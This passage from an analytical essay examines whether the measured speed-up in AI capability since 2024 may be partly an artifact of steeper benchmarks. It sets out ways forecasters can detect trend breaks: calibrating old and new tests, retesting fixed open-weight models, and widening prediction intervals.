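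A forecast could go wrong if difficulty rises at a different rate for tasks longer than those analyzed. If it rose twice as fast with each doubling of task length, the time horizon of an AI improving at a constant rate would grow half as fast as before. Any steeper rise would therefore register as a significant slowdown at k = 0.5. If difficulty barely rose with task length, the time horizon would grow faster, which could hide a real slowdown.

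Time horizon can be checked against the ECI, and both sped up in 2024. But Lewis, who argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, suggests that the same artifact may explain both speedups. Around that time, both measures began to rely on harder tests that distinguish more sharply between models, so the same improvement would produce a larger rise in score.

For the ECI, Lewis finds that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. For time horizon, the cause would be a shift between two kinds of task. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly single steps in software work, and most of the rest are longer jobs. A longer job requires many steps in a row to succeed, so a small improvement in each step greatly raises the chance of finishing the job. METR's scores began to rise faster at about the time models had solved the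 short tasks and moved on to the long ones. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark with a shallow slope.

Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. Epoch AI's method estimates a slope for each benchmark, which should correct for steeper ones, but the correction is reliable only if scores on every benchmark follow an S-curve of the same shape. The timing also fits the simpler explanation that reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, really did improve faster. I think the artifact is more likely to explain part of the acceleration than all of it.

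Even a partial artifact would matter for the baseline. In the extreme case, where steeper tests stretch the scale in full proportion to their steepness, the ECI's 14 points a year would be about 9 on the older scale. If the next benchmarks were as shallow as the old ones, the recorded pace would fall to 67% of the baseline with no change in AI. Real progress would then need to slow by only a quarter for the index to record a significant slowdown.

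Agreement between published results is also weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, 52 (73%) come from METR's time-horizon program, so an error in METR's tasks or scoring would affect most of the evidence. By a standard measure of concentration, the 71 results are equivalent to fewer than two equally represented sources.

### Guarding against breaks

When a test changes, its developers can run the same AI systems on the old and new versions so that forecasters can convert scores between them. Costa calculates that with seven systems, forecasters can reliably detect a slope only if it differs from 1 by at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems for METR's tasks and 23 for a pair of general-knowledge tests. Fewer might be enough if testers chose systems that covered the whole range of earlier scores.

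Costa also recommends retesting a fixed panel of open-weight models. Anyone can save such a model and rerun it years later, so a change in its score means that the test or the way people run it has changed. The panel would also help fill the gap in the compute data, because developers of open-weight models usually publish enough to estimate their training compute.

Forecasters can report their errors separately for each forecast length, since an average across all lengths would hide how quickly the errors grow. There are very few independent tests of long forecasts. METR's record starts with a model from February 2019. If the first fit uses at least two years of data, the rest of the record contains 11 non-overlapping six-month periods, five one-year periods and only one complete three-year period. Overlapping periods add test results, but they mostly repeat the same information.

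Prediction intervals also need to be wide enough to allow for breaks. Müller and Watson's forecasts of American growth and inflation for 2014 to 2039 give a rough idea of how much wider they should be. Müller and Watson used 68 years of data to forecast 25 years ahead, a ratio close to that of a three-year AI forecast based on the record since 2019.

| Series | 90% interval assuming a constant average | Robust 90% interval | Increase in width |
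|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per person | 0.9% to 3.0% | −0.3% to 3.0% | 1.6 times |
| Inflation | 1.4% to 5.7% | −2.6% to 6.8% | 2.2 times |

All of the extra width for growth was on the low side. Widening the AI random walk by the same factors raises its three-year error from 1.27 doublings to between 2.0 and 2.8, and the chance of a significant slowdown from 0.9% to between 7% and 14%. Economic growth may be a poor guide to AI. An interval based only on the pace since September 2024 would need to be even wider.

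A forecast based on drivers should also check the mechanism behind it. Before 2005, engineers could track voltage and power density as well as clock speed. AI researchers could do the equivalent by training models of several sizes with the same methods every year or so and measuring how much capability each tenfold increase in compute adds. If the gain shrinks while the overall trend still looks strong, a forecaster should raise the probability of a slowdown before it shows up in new releases.
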